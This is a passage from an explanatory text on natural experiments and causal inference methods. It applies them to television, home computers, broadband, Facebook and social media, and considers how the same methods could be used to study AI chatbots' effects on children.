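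But wet and dry counties differ in many other ways. Seattle and Portland, for instance, are both on the wet side of the mountains, and cities have more specialists who can diagnose autism. The researchers therefore also compared children born in different years in the same county, and found that those whose first three years were unusually wet were more likely to later be diagnosed with autism. Like Gentzkow and Shapiro's comparison of grades within a city, this comparison removes fixed local differences, such as a long-established hospital.

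The last step is to convert an effect of rain into an effect of television. In its simplest form, this is the same division that turns an effect of access into an effect of use:

effect of viewing = (change in autism per inch of rain) ÷ (change in viewing per inch of rain)

Waldman and colleagues estimated that just under 40 percent of autism diagnoses in the three states resulted from television that children watched because of precipitation. But their viewing data came from a separate survey, so they had no record of how much television the children with autism had watched. The link between precipitation and diagnoses is evidence about television only if precipitation affects diagnoses in no other way.

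### How rain could affect diagnoses without television

Rain affects much more of a small child's day than time spent watching television. Waldman conceded to Whitehouse that it could also affect household mould. Scientific American's *Rain man* lists other possibilities the researchers raised: children who stay indoors get less sunlight and may lack vitamin D, they breathe in more chemicals from household cleaners, and rain itself carries chemicals. Rain could also raise the rate of autism diagnosis without raising the rate of autism. If children catch more infections in a wet winter, they see doctors more often, which gives doctors more chances to notice signs of autism.

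Comparing birth years within a county does not rule out mould, sunlight or infections as explanations, because they also change with the weather from year to year.

Small violations can produce large errors, because the method divides by the change in viewing. Suppose that children in wet years watch six more minutes of television a day, or 0.1 hours, and that wet years bring one extra diagnosis per 10,000 children. Dividing 1 by 0.1 gives 10 extra diagnoses per 10,000 children for each daily hour of television. If mould caused that one extra diagnosis, the true effect of television is zero, and the method has turned a tiny effect of mould into a large effect of television. In general:

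estimated effect = true effect + (effect of rain by other routes ÷ change in viewing caused by rain)

The actual change in viewing was probably even smaller than six minutes. If a wet county gets 60 inches of precipitation a year and a dry one gets 15, the extra 45 inches, at 27 minutes per inch, add about 20 hours of television a year, or just over three minutes a day. Light rain may keep children inside as well as heavy rain does, but even 100 extra wet days at 27 minutes each would add only about seven minutes a day. So little television seems unlikely to explain most of a twofold difference in autism rates, even if some children are highly vulnerable.

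The researchers' second instrument was the share of households that subscribed to cable television. Among children born in California and Pennsylvania between 1972 and 1989, autism rates rose faster where subscriptions rose faster, and the researchers attributed about 17 percent of the increase to cable. A second instrument that gives the same result usually strengthens the case, and mould could not explain a link with cable. But families choose whether to subscribe, so this instrument reintroduces the problem of selection. Places where more families could afford cable may also have been places where more parents sought a diagnosis, at a time when awareness of autism was growing and its definition was widening.

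### The researchers' reply

Waldman and colleagues wrote that only direct tests could settle the question. They still advised parents to limit early television in the meantime, because they saw "little downside" in doing so. Ami Klin, who directed Yale's autism programme, saw a considerable downside. He told Whitehouse that publicising an unpublished theory hurt families, who had already lived through the discredited idea that cold mothers cause autism. Other critics pointed to autistic children who had never watched television, and Waldman replied that there were probably other triggers too.

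Urban children might simply be diagnosed more often, but Waldman told Scientific American that the study had controlled for medical centres, wealth and parents' education. The exclusion restriction was harder to defend, and the researchers largely stopped defending it. When a medical journal published the rainfall study in 2008, they concluded only that some unknown trigger associated with precipitation might exist. That conclusion is much easier to defend, but it gives parents no information about television. In the Los Angeles Times's *Autism higher for kids in rainy climes*, Engel presented television and vitamin D deficiency as competing explanations.

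The political scientist Jonathan Mellon later extended the objection to weather instruments in general. *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (2024) reviewed social science studies and found nearly 200 variables that researchers had linked to weather. Each is a possible violation of the exclusion restriction for a study that uses weather to isolate the effect of something else.

### Outages, weather and broadband as instruments for AI

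Chatbot outages look like a better instrument than rain because a server failure has no obvious connection with any particular child, but they can affect children in other ways than by cutting off the chatbot. If ChatGPT fails on the evening before a test, researchers could compare pupils who lost access with pupils in another time zone who were asleep. But the failure may also disable other school software, stop teachers from preparing lessons or lead them to postpone a deadline, any of which could affect marks. Outages may also be more common when demand is high, such as in exam season. Suddenly losing access to an AI companion may upset a child who relies on it, so her mood that evening would reflect the loss rather than the effects of months of use. An outage of a few hours also can't reveal effects that take years to develop.

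Using weather to study chatbots has the same problems as using it to study television. A wet weekend may lead a lonely boy to talk to an AI companion for longer, but it also stops him from playing football with his friends, and he may watch more videos and get less exercise. If he is lonelier by Monday, these other changes may be the cause, rather than the chatbot. In a study of AI tutors, bad weather can also affect children by making them miss school or giving them more time for homework.

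Differences in broadband speed last long enough to affect a childhood, but speed can affect the outcome in even more ways other than through AI use. Faster connections make streaming, gaming and social media easier, let parents work from home and give pupils better access to other learning websites. Richer areas often get them first. Because text chatbots need very little bandwidth, speed may hardly change how much children use them. Dividing by such a small change would greatly magnify any effect of video or gaming, as it did the effect of mould in the example above.

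Researchers studying AI have one advantage over Waldman and colleagues, because they can measure their instrument's effects before chatbots existed. Suppose a wet month before exams lowered scores by 2 points on average in the years up to 2022, and by 3 points afterwards. The 2 points cannot be due to chatbots, so only the extra point could be evidence of their effect. Even this requires rain's other effects to have stayed the same, which they may not have if children now spend wet afternoons watching short videos instead of reading.

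## Home computers and broadband: income cut-offs and telephone exchange boundaries

In 2008 the Romanian government offered poor families 200-euro vouchers for a home computer, and more families applied than it could pay for. It ranked the 52,212 eligible applicants by income per family member and gave vouchers to the poorest 35,484. The cut-off was a monthly income of 62.58 lei per person, about $27. A family with 62 lei per person got a voucher and a family with 63 lei did not, but there is no other reason to expect their children to differ.

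In *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital*, Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2010) used this cut-off to study how a home computer affects children. About a year after the vouchers went out, they and the polling company Gallup interviewed 3,354 of the families that had applied.

### Measuring a jump at the cut-off

Comparing all the winners with all the losers would be misleading, because the winners were poorer. A regression discontinuity avoids this by estimating how an outcome changes with income on each side of the cut-off, then measuring the gap between the two lines at the cut-off itself. Suppose the line for families with vouchers predicts an average mathematics grade of 7.2 out of 10 at an income of 62.58 lei, and the line for the other families predicts 7.7. At that point the two groups have the same income and differ only in the voucher, so its estimated effect is -0.5.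 In slightly simplified notation, the equation is:

grade(i) = τ × voucher(i) + f(income(i)) + δ × X(i) + ε(i)

Here voucher(i) is 1 if child i's family won a voucher and 0 otherwise, and τ is the jump at the cut-off. f(income) is the line or curve that relates grades to income, and its slope can differ on either side of the cut-off. X(i) covers characteristics such as the child's age and the education of the head of the household, and ε(i) is the remainder. The same method works with any rule with a threshold, such as a minimum age.

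Researchers also have to choose how far from the cut-off to look. Families within 1 leu of it are almost identical, but there are too few of them for a precise estimate. Malamud and Pop-Eleches preferred a range of 30 lei on each side, or incomes from about 33 to 93 lei. The richest families in that range had nearly three times the income of the poorest, so the estimate depends on drawing the lines correctly. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with ranges of 60, 15 and 7.5 lei, and with curves instead of straight lines.

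The design fails if families can choose which side of the cut-off they are on. If parents had known the limit, those with 65 lei might have reported 62, and the children just below the cut-off would have had the most determined parents. Nobody knew the limit beforehand, because it depended on how many families applied and how poor they were. In the previous two years almost every applicant had won a voucher, so few families had a reason to understate their income slightly.

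Malamud and Pop-Eleches also looked for signs of cheating, which would have left unusually many families just below 62.58 lei and unusually few just above it. They found no such bunching. They then checked whether ten background characteristics, such as the age and ethnicity of the head of the household, jumped at the cut-off. Only the child's sex did, and one jump in ten tests could easily be due to chance.

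### Lower grades, better computer skills

Winning a voucher raised the chance of having a computer at home by more than 50 percentage points and increased children's computer use by about three hours a week. It lowered their grades in mathematics, Romanian and English by about a third of an SD, or half a point on the ten-point scale. But it raised their scores by about a third of an SD on both a test of computer skills and Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which children complete patterns of shapes. Malamud and Pop-Eleches found no clear effect on behaviour, self-esteem or health.

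The loss in grades is more robust than the gain on the reasoning test. When Malamud and Pop-Eleches looked only at families very close to the cut-off, the loss was, if anything, larger, but the gain shrank substantially. They note that the test may partly measure spatial ability, which computer games could improve without improving general reasoning.

Games probably explain much of the pattern. Children whose families won a voucher were 14 percentage points more likely to play computer games every day, and less likely to read for pleasure daily. They may also have done less homework, but these estimates were imprecise. The education ministry had offered 530 free multimedia lessons with the computers, but someone had to install them, and only 9 percent of the families interviewed had any educational software. Just 1.5 percent of children used a computer for homework every day.

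The loss in grades was about half as large for children whose parents had rules about homework. Rules about computer use had no effect on grades and reduced the gain in computer skills. These comparisons are weaker evidence, because parents who set rules probably differ in other ways from parents who don't.

A researcher using an ordinary survey would have reached the opposite conclusion about grades. Among families who did not win a voucher, children with a computer at home had higher grades than children without one, presumably because families with computers differed in other ways that affect grades.

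The result describes families living on about $27 per person a month, and a regression discontinuity cannot show what a computer would have done for richer families. The grades came from interviews with parents and children rather than from a common test. Grades partly depend on homework, so a child who neglects it can get lower grades without having learned much less. An AI tutor could bias grades in the opposite direction by raising a child's homework marks without teaching her anything.

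Randomized trials elsewhere have not found the same loss. Malamud (2019), in *The Effect of Home Computers and the Internet on Children's Human Capital*, describes a trial with 1,123 pupils in California, where free home computers had no effect on grades or test scores after nine months. As with television, a computer's effect on schoolwork seems to depend on what children do with it and what they would have done otherwise.

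### English neighbours with different broadband speeds

Very few of the Romanian families had an internet connection, and the voucher did not change that. To study the effects of the internet, researchers in England used telephone exchange boundaries instead of an income limit.

English home broadband in the 2000s mostly ran over copper telephone lines, and was slower the further a home was from its telephone exchange. *UK's Broadband Local Loop Lengths* (MarkJ, 2005) reports that the fastest type then available could deliver 24 megabits per second (Mbit/s) within 300 metres of the exchange, but at most 8 Mbit/s at 3,000 metres. Each exchange served its own area, so next-door neighbours could have very different speeds if a boundary ran between them and one's exchange was much further away. These boundaries were unmarked and depended largely on how many lines each exchange could handle. Researchers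 could therefore compare pupils just either side of a boundary, using distance from the boundary as the Romanian study used income.

Faber, Sanchis-Guarner and Weinhardt (2015), in *ICT and Education*, compared pupils across more than 20,000 telephone exchange boundaries. They estimated that even large differences in broadband speed had no effect on attainment, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but small effects. Pupils with faster connections seemed to consume more online content, but their study time did not differ significantly.

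*Home Broadband and Human Capital Formation* (Sanchis-Guarner, Montalbán and Weinhardt, 2021), a later paper by two of the same researchers and a new co-author, estimated that each extra Mbit/s raised the test scores of 14-year-olds by 1.37 percentile ranks, or 0.05 SD. If the effect were proportional, a difference of 3 Mbit/s would raise scores by 0.15 SD, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding of a precise zero.

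The pupils' ages may explain part of the disagreement. Faber and colleagues studied primary as well as secondary pupils, and a seven-year-old in 2005 had little use for the internet in schoolwork. If only older pupils benefited, including younger ones would lower the average effect.

The period and the range of speeds also matter. The later estimate covers 2005 to 2008, when an extra 1 Mbit/s could make a slow connection usable for research, though it would make almost no difference to a home that already had 50 Mbit/s. Even in those years, extra speed probably helped less as connections got faster. *Speed 2.0*, a study of English house prices from 1995 to 2010, found that buyers paid more for faster broadband but that each further increase in speed added less to the price. An analysis that gives more weight to big differences between fast connections could miss a gain from small improvements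 to slow ones.

These explanations are plausible but leave one contradiction. Faber and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent studying online, while Montalban and colleagues (2024), in a later version of the second paper, attribute the gains to more educational use of the internet. The papers share two researchers and nearly the same design, so their differences show how much an estimate can depend on which pupils, years and speeds the analysts include. A single boundary study of AI would warrant caution for the same reason.

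House prices also raise a doubt about the design. If buyers pay more for a fast connection, richer families may gather on the fast side of a boundary, just as Romanian parents who knew the income limit might have arranged to fall below it. Sanchis-Guarner and colleagues had data on house prices and local amenities, so they could check for differences between the two sides. The later versions of their paper also use value-added scores, which measure a pupil's progress since an earlier test. These scores remove any head start, but they don't remove a difference in how fast children from richer homes progress.

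The gains went mainly to high-ability pupils and to those whose families earned too much to qualify for free school meals. In the published version, Sanchis-Guarner and colleagues (2025) add that only pupils at schools with faster broadband benefited. Perhaps those schools set work that pupils could continue online at home. If AI works in the same way, an AI tutor at home might help only children whose teachers know how to build on it. A study that ignored differences between schools would then average those children's gains with the results of children who didn't benefit.

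### The same pupils before and after getting a computer

Where there is no cut-off or boundary to use, researchers can compare the same child at different times. Vigdor, Ladd and Martinez (2014), in *Scaling the Digital Divide*, compared North Carolina pupils' test scores before and after they had a computer at home. They also used differences in when high-speed internet reached the state's postal districts. The data covered more than 500,000 pupils in grades five to eight from 2000 to 2005, according to eSchool News' *Study questions digital divide efforts* (2010).

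Reading and mathematics scores fell slightly after computers and broadband arrived, and the losses persisted. Malamud puts them at 0.01 to 0.03 standard deviations, the largest of which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The Romanian estimate is at least ten times as large, but it is for grades rather than test scores, and for much poorer families.

Comparing a pupil with herself over time controls for everything about her that stays the same, such as her parents' education, but not for whatever led her family to buy a computer that year. Her parents might have bought one because her marks had started to slip, which would make the computer look harmful. Or a new job might have brought in more money and left them less time to help with homework, which would mix the computer's effect with the effect of less parental help. The Romanian design is stronger here because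 a budget limit decided which families got the voucher. The advantage of the North Carolina study is that it is large enough to detect effects far too small to show up in a survey of a few thousand families.

Vigdor and colleagues concluded that giving every family a computer and fast internet would widen the gaps in achievement between groups of pupils. The gains in England also went mainly to better-off children. Television showed roughly the opposite pattern, since where its effects differed, they were better for children in less advantaged homes. This may be because a broadcaster chose what every child saw, while a child with a computer has to choose between an encyclopedia and a game, and only some have a parent nearby to influence the choice. A chatbot is much more like a computer in this respect.

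### Fibre and adolescent mental health in Spain

Test scores would not capture most of what parents fear from AI companions. The closest precedent for studying mental health is the rollout of fibre-optic broadband in Spain, which reached the provinces at different speeds between 2007 and 2019. *High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health* (Arenas-Arroyo, Fernandez-Kranz and Nollenberger, 2022) combines data on the rollout with hospital records of adolescents' behavioural and mental health diagnoses.

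Diagnoses rose significantly among girls where fibre became available, but not among boys. Girls also accounted for all of the increase in addictive internet use and all of the decline in time adolescents spent sleeping, doing homework and seeing family and friends. Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues found no sign that online bullying had increased. They report that fast internet contributed to a significant rise in adolescent suicide, with larger effects among girls.

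The changes in sleep and friendship make the result more believable because they suggest how a broadband connection could harm a girl's health. In a similar study in Italy, Dante Donati and colleagues linked hospital records to the spread of broadband across municipalities and found more mental health diagnoses, particularly among people exposed at younger ages, according to Columbia Business School.

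However, hospital records include only people whose problems brought them to a hospital, so they would miss a boy who became lonely and withdrawn but never saw a doctor. The number of recorded cases can also rise because families seek help sooner. As with Norwegian cable, the comparison would be misleading if families' willingness to seek help changed fastest in the places that got the technology first.

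Fibre also spread in the same years as smartphones. A girl with fast wireless internet in her bedroom could stay up late watching videos or using social media on her phone. Researchers cannot tell from the Spanish design which of these harmed her, or whether losing sleep to a games console would have been as harmful.

### Separating AI from everything else online

Comparing children with different connection speeds can show only the combined effect of everything online, so it cannot separate the effect of chatbots from the effects of other online technologies.

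A recent American study of home broadband may also have picked up effects of AI. *Home Broadband and Student Achievement* (Pardo and colleagues, 2026) examined a federal subsidy that took $30 a month off the internet bills of 23 million low-income households. Across 7,825 school districts, doubling the number of households using the subsidy was associated with a fall in disadvantaged pupils' achievement of 0.02 SD in mathematics and 0.05 SD in reading. A check on pupils who were not disadvantaged, and so should not have been affected, supported the result. But the data run from the 2021–22 school year to 2023–24, and ChatGPT was released during that period, so some of this fall, or none of it, could come from pupils who let a chatbot do their reading.

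To isolate the effect of AI, researchers need a rule that changes access to AI without changing access to a device or an internet connection. Regional differences in the use of AI textbooks come closer to this than differences in broadband. A randomized trial in Lima, which Malamud also describes, shows how to separate the effects of a device and an internet connection. The researchers gave laptops to 540 of 2,457 primary-school children, chosen at random, and a year later gave free high-speed internet to about 350 of them, again at random. Comparing the children who had both with those who had only a laptop isolates the effect of the internet. Internet access improved the children's internet skills by about 0.3 SD but had no significant effect on their school achievement five months later. A government could add a third step by giving AI subscriptions to some of the children who already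 have both.

A subsidy with an income limit could do the same without a lottery. Suppose a ministry paid for AI subscriptions for applicants who already had a computer and an internet connection, starting with the poorest, until the money ran out. Researchers could compare children whose family incomes were just above and just below the limit, as in Romania. The comparison would work only if the same limit didn't decide anything else. If it also decided who got free school meals, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the subscriptions from the effect of the meals.

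Free chatbots would make this study much harder than the Romanian one. The voucher raised computer ownership by about 50 percentage points. If a subsidy raised regular use of AI by 10 points, because most children without the subsidy used a free version, the difference in outcomes between the groups would be a fifth as large, even if the effect per user were the same. Detecting it would take about 25 times as many families, or about 84,000 instead of 3,354. The ministry could make the effect easier to detect by subsidizing something that has no good free equivalent.

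The gap between the groups also tends to close over time, which is a serious problem for long-run research. Four years after the 2005 round of the Romanian programme, Malamud and Pop-Eleches interviewed 647 families from that round. By then, winners were only 17 percentage points more likely than losers to have a computer, partly because losers could apply again. The estimates still suggested lower grades, but they were too imprecise to be conclusive. A ministry that wanted to know the effect of five years of AI would have to give subscriptions to one group of children and withhold them from the other for all five years, which may be hard to defend if the subscriptions help.

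Some AI features run only on devices with a powerful enough chip, which could provide another cut-off. Families who buy newer devices are probably richer, so comparing children by device alone would suffer from selection bias. But if a software update switches the AI features on, researchers can use difference-in-differences, with owners of older devices as the unexposed group. The comparison would be cleaner with school laptops, because the device a child gets depends on when the school last placed a bulk order, not on the family's budget. It would still miss the effects of chatbots that children can open in a browser on either device.

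Even a subscription that isolates the effect of AI may combine the effects of a tutor and a companion. A girl might use the same general-purpose chatbot for algebra and for advice about a friend, and her mood a year later would reflect both uses. Subsidizing a product that handles only schoolwork would avoid this problem, provided that she did not spend the time it saved her talking to another chatbot.

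## Facebook's spread across American colleges and the smartphone dispute

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and added other American colleges in batches until it opened to the general public in September 2006. Before then, students could join only with an email address from a college it had added. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this staggered rollout to estimate how Facebook affected students' mental health. The design resembles Gentzkow and Shapiro's study of television, with colleges in place of cities.

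The researchers collected launch dates for 775 colleges. They took the first 100 from earlier studies and worked out the rest from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the colleges with access. They matched these dates to the National College Health Assessment, a survey that colleges can choose to run twice a year. The survey had more than 430,000 responses from 2000 to 2008, though not every college with a launch date took part. To protect privacy, the survey's owner removed the colleges' names and revealed only the semester each one got Facebook. The study therefore compares four groups of colleges, one for each semester from spring 2004 to autumn 2005.

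### What happened to students' mental health

Students joined quickly, and by September 2005 the first 100 colleges had 86 Facebook users for every 100 undergraduates. After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15). The index combined symptoms such as hopelessness and anxiety with diagnoses and treatment for depression. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that the increase is equivalent to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 percent, or to about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job on mental health.

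The 0.085 SD estimate is the effect of access to Facebook, since the survey did not record who had an account. If about 85 percent of students joined and Facebook affected only them, the effect of use would be 0.085 divided by 0.85, or 0.10 SD. But the estimate also includes spillovers, such as when a student without an account missed parties that her friends organised on Facebook.

Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. An index of these reports rose by 0.067 SD, and the share who blamed depression, anxiety or seasonal depression rose by 3 percentage points from 13 percent. The estimated effect on their grades was small and imprecise. The survey asked only for a cumulative average in broad bands (A, B, C, or D/F), and students had often earned much of that average before Facebook arrived, so the study can't show whether they learned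 less.

Braghieri and colleagues also compared students at the same college in the same semester. By early spring 2006, Facebook had been available to a first-year at Harvard for one full semester and to a final-year student for more than three. Mental health was worse among students with longer exposure. An event that affected all students at a college equally could not explain this pattern, but one that affected older students more could.

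### Comparing oneself with other students

The researchers think Facebook harmed students mainly by encouraging them to compare themselves with others. A student who spent Saturday night alone could look through photographs of other students' evenings. The effect was significantly larger for students who lived off campus and for those with credit card debt, who may have felt they compared badly with their classmates. The estimates were also larger for students who were overweight, had jobs or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, but these differences were not statistically significant on their own.

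Facebook's arrival also led students to think that their classmates drank more, but reports of actual drinking changed much less. Students' guesses became no more accurate and, on one measure, less accurate. This fits the idea that they took a selection of party photographs as typical of their classmates' lives.

Other explanations have weaker support. The share of students who said that the internet or computer games were a problem rose by about 5 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. If Facebook had merely made students more willing to admit to mental illness, fewer of them should have skipped the survey's questions about it, but the number of missing answers did not change.

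One reason not to apply the Facebook study's 0.085 SD estimate to AI companions is that a chatbot has no social life for students to compare with their own. It could harm a lonely student in other ways, such as by taking up time she would have spent with friends, but the study did not measure those.

### Elite universities and community colleges

Facebook started with Harvard and other elite universities and tended to reach community colleges late, so the order of its spread was not random. Students in the first group of colleges already had worse mental health than those in the last, by about as much as the estimated effect of Facebook. In *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), Dean Eckles argued that the mental health of such different students might not have followed parallel trends without Facebook.

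A difference in starting levels can bias a difference-in-differences estimate, even though the method subtracts it. Suppose that 30 in 100 students at an elite university are distressed, and 20 in 100 at a community college. If a national trend raises distress by a tenth at both, the figures become 33 and 22, a rise of 3 points at the university and 2 at the community college. If only the university has Facebook, a researcher using this method would wrongly attribute one extra distressed student in every 100 to Facebook.

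When Braghieri and colleagues left out the first group of colleges, the estimate fell to 0.059 SD (standard error 0.040) and was no longer statistically significant. The difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. The researchers replied to Eckles that omitting the first group could understate the average effect, because its students were more vulnerable and had used Facebook for longer. He answered that greater vulnerability was a further reason to doubt parallel trends.

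The groups' mental health seemed to move together before Facebook arrived, but the estimates for those years are too imprecise to rule out a modest difference in trends. Comparing students within the same college answers the objection better, because it does not require Harvard and a community college to have had the same trend.

### When early adopters make a poor control group

The main estimate also relies on a method that researchers had used for decades before they understood one of its flaws. A two-way fixed effects regression gives every group of colleges and every period its own baseline, then estimates a single effect for Facebook. In simplified notation:

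distress(g, t) = α(g) + δ(t) + β × Facebook(g, t) + ε(g, t)

Here α(g) and δ(t) are the baselines, and β is the estimated effect of Facebook. This estimate can be biased when colleges get Facebook at different times and its effect grows over time.

Suppose Facebook raises distress by 1 point in a campus's first year with it and by 3 points in the second. Without Facebook, distress at both campuses in this table would have stayed at 10.

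| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early campus (Facebook from year 2) | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Late campus (Facebook from year 3) | 10 | 10 | 11 |

From year 1 to year 2, the early campus gains 1 point and the late campus gains nothing, which gives the correct effect of 1. From year 2 to year 3, the late campus gains 1 point, but the early campus gains 2 because Facebook's effect there is still growing. Using the early campus as the control gives 1 minus 2, or -1, as if Facebook had improved mental health. The regression averages the two comparisons, so the result is zero even though every true effect is positive.

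The regression can even give an estimate with the wrong sign. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, give an example in which the effect grows from 1 to 4 but the regression estimate is -0.5. If the effect stayed at 1, this error would not occur, because the early campus's outcome would not change between years 2 and 3.

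The solution is to stop using campuses that already have Facebook as controls, which *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) calls the "forbidden comparison". Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect for each group of campuses in each period:

effect(g, t) = [Y(g, t) − Y(g, g−1)] − [Y(C, t) − Y(C, g−1)]

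Y(g, t) is average distress in year t at campuses that got Facebook in year g, so g−1 is their last year without it. C is a comparison group of campuses that never get Facebook or, in another version of the method, don't have it yet. Suppose a third campus never gets Facebook and stays at 10. The early campus's effect is then 1 in year 2 and 3 in year 3, and the late campus's effect is 1 in year 3. Researchers can average these effects in whatever way suits their question. A simple average is about 1.7.

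De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's solution compares places that have just changed with those that have not changed over the same period. Braghieri and colleagues tried both newer methods and two others, and all four showed the harm growing after Facebook arrived, while the older method showed it staying nearly flat. The 0.085 SD estimate comes from the older method, whose flaw probably makes the estimate too small.

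With the newer methods, the researchers could follow the effects for only two semesters after the one in which Facebook arrived, because after that every group of colleges had it. These methods still require parallel trends, so Eckles's objection remains.

Researchers disagree about how often the flaw matters. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille reanalysed two published data sets, and their estimate differed significantly from the older method's in both. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) includes 100 comparisons from 11 papers whose control variables changed over time, and the estimate's sign changed in only 3 percent of them. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) argues that the older method can still be useful, because every method involves a compromise between assumptions. The flaw is hard to ignore in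 research on child development, where the question is often whether effects build up over years. If an AI tutor helped pupils more each year, using early-adopting schools as controls for later ones could make it look useless.

### The smartphone dispute

The Facebook study is now part of a larger argument over whether smartphones and social media caused much of the recent rise in teenage distress, as the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge claim. Part of their case is that depression among American teenagers began to rise sharply in the early 2010s, when smartphones were becoming common. Braghieri and colleagues cite a similar rise among young adults. The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year grew by 83 percent between 2008 and 2018.

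Timing alone is weak evidence, because a national trend has no comparison group. Eckles complains about people drawing a vertical line on a graph at the year a technology arrived and treating whatever follows as its effect. Anything else that changed in those years could also explain the trend. From their estimate of Facebook's effect, Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could account for about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among college students from 2000 to 2019. The calculation assumes that the effect stayed the same for 15 years and did not build up with use, although their results suggest that it did build up.

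In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski made the opposite case using surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. They ran thousands of models and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied that the analysis had hidden a stronger link between social media and poor mental health among girls, because it combined all kinds of screen use and grouped girls with boys.

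An effect can matter even if it explains only a tiny share of the variation in mental health. If half of students had Facebook and it worsened their mental health by 0.085 SD, Facebook would explain 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.085², or about 0.2 percent of the variation. Braghieri and colleagues equate the same effect with two more depressed students in every 100. Orben and Przybylski's result therefore makes a large average effect unlikely if the correlation reflects cause and effect, but it does not rule out an effect of this size.

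The correlation may not reflect cause and effect. In a 2024 review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, the psychologist Candice Odgers argued that the links researchers do find over time suggest that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently. Such reverse causation can explain a link between distress and hours online, but it does not explain the Facebook study's finding that distress rose after the site's launch, because a depressed student could not make Facebook arrive at her college sooner.

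Experiments could also settle the direction of causation, but researchers dispute what they show. Christopher Ferguson combined experiments on reducing social media use and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch said in After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* that his analysis got some effect sizes and sample sizes wrong. Jané (2024) accepted some of their points in *A Response to Jonathan Haidt’s Response* but said they misunderstood how meta-analysis works. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025), replying to other critics, complained of "overconfident, unevidenced claims" about technology and mental health in popular books and on Substack.

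One experiment does agree closely with the Facebook study. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for a month, and their results imply that using it raised a measure of depression by 0.09 SD. Braghieri and colleagues found a rise of 0.07 SD on a similar measure. Together, the two studies make it fairly believable that Facebook causes a small harm on average, at least to adults. They are much weaker evidence about how smartphones affect 12-year-olds.

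### Comparing reported screen time with phone records

Much smartphone research depends on people's estimates of their own screen time, which are often wrong. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10 percent of estimates were within 5 percent of the time that devices recorded.

Children's estimates of their phone use are no better. In *Passive Sensing of Preteens' Smartphone Use*, an app recorded how long 67 American preteens used their phones. The correlation between the preteens' estimates and the app's records was 0.49, and 79 percent underestimated their use. Their parents' estimates did not correlate significantly with the records. The direction of the error varies between studies. In *Likes and impulsivity*, 71 percent of participants overestimated their screen time.

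If these errors are unrelated to well-being, they make a real link look weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between reported and actual use

If the true correlation were 0.10 and reports were as accurate as the preteens', a survey would show a correlation of 0.049. The share of variation explained would fall from 1 percent to about 0.24 percent. Some of the small correlations in the smartphone dispute may therefore be underestimates.

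But errors can also create a link that does not exist. A girl who feels miserable may overestimate how much time she spent on her phone. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared phone records with reports from 495 adolescents. Their estimates of social media use over the past year were linked to symptoms such as anxiety and low mood, but the time their phones recorded was not. This suggests that reporting errors might create such a link but does not establish it, because the link was very weak and the phone records covered a different period. Both measures were linked to behaviour problems such as aggression.

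The Facebook study avoids this problem by using launch dates instead of reported hours. Researchers studying AI could use chatbot companies' logs, which would record time and content more accurately than a child could remember them. But researchers still could not tell from accurate logs why one child talked to a chatbot for longer than another.

### Italian pupils who opened accounts early

*Longitudinal effect of early social media use on standardized learning outcomes* (Gui, Respi and colleagues, 2026) looked at the age at which children first joined social media instead of their hours of use. The researchers asked pupils aged about 15 to 17 in Lombardy, Italy, in which school year they had opened their first account, and linked the answers of 5,227 pupils to national test results from grades 2, 5, 8 and 10. They compared pupils who had joined in grade 6, at age 11 or 12, with similar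 pupils who had waited until at least grade 9, at about 14. They did the same for pupils who had joined in grades 7 and 8.

By grade 8, pupils who had opened an account in grade 6 were 0.22 SD behind in Italian and 0.18 SD behind in mathematics. By grade 10 they were still 0.22 SD behind in Italian, and the gap in mathematics had grown to 0.27 SD. Gui and colleagues equate 0.2 SD with about six months of schooling. The losses were smaller for pupils who joined later. Those who opened an account in grade 8 were 0.11 SD behind in both subjects by grade 10. Gui and colleagues detected no effect on English, perhaps because pupils saw a lot of it online.

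The study would be a natural experiment if the age at which children joined were as good as chance. The children's backgrounds show that it was not:

| | Joined in grade 6 | Joined in grade 9 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents have a degree | 11% | 22% |
| Lives with both parents | 80% | 88% |
| Had a smartphone in primary school | 44% | 13% |
| Ever had parental controls | 39% | 59% |
| Italian mark in grade 5 (SD from average) | -0.03 | 0.17 |

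These differences existed before most of the effects could have begun, and families usually decide when a child gets a phone. To correct for the differences, Gui and colleagues gave more weight to late joiners who resembled early joiners in family background, earlier use of technology and grade 5 results. They then used difference-in-differences to compare the pupils' later progress.

The weighting makes the groups equal in grade 5 by design, so only the grade 2 tests can show whether they had been progressing at the same rate. The groups did not differ significantly in grade 2. The researchers also calculated how large a violation of parallel trends would overturn the results. For pupils who joined in grade 6, the grade 10 loss in mathematics remained significant even if the groups had diverged by twice as much as they had before. For those who joined in grade 8, a much smaller divergence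 was enough to make the effect uncertain.

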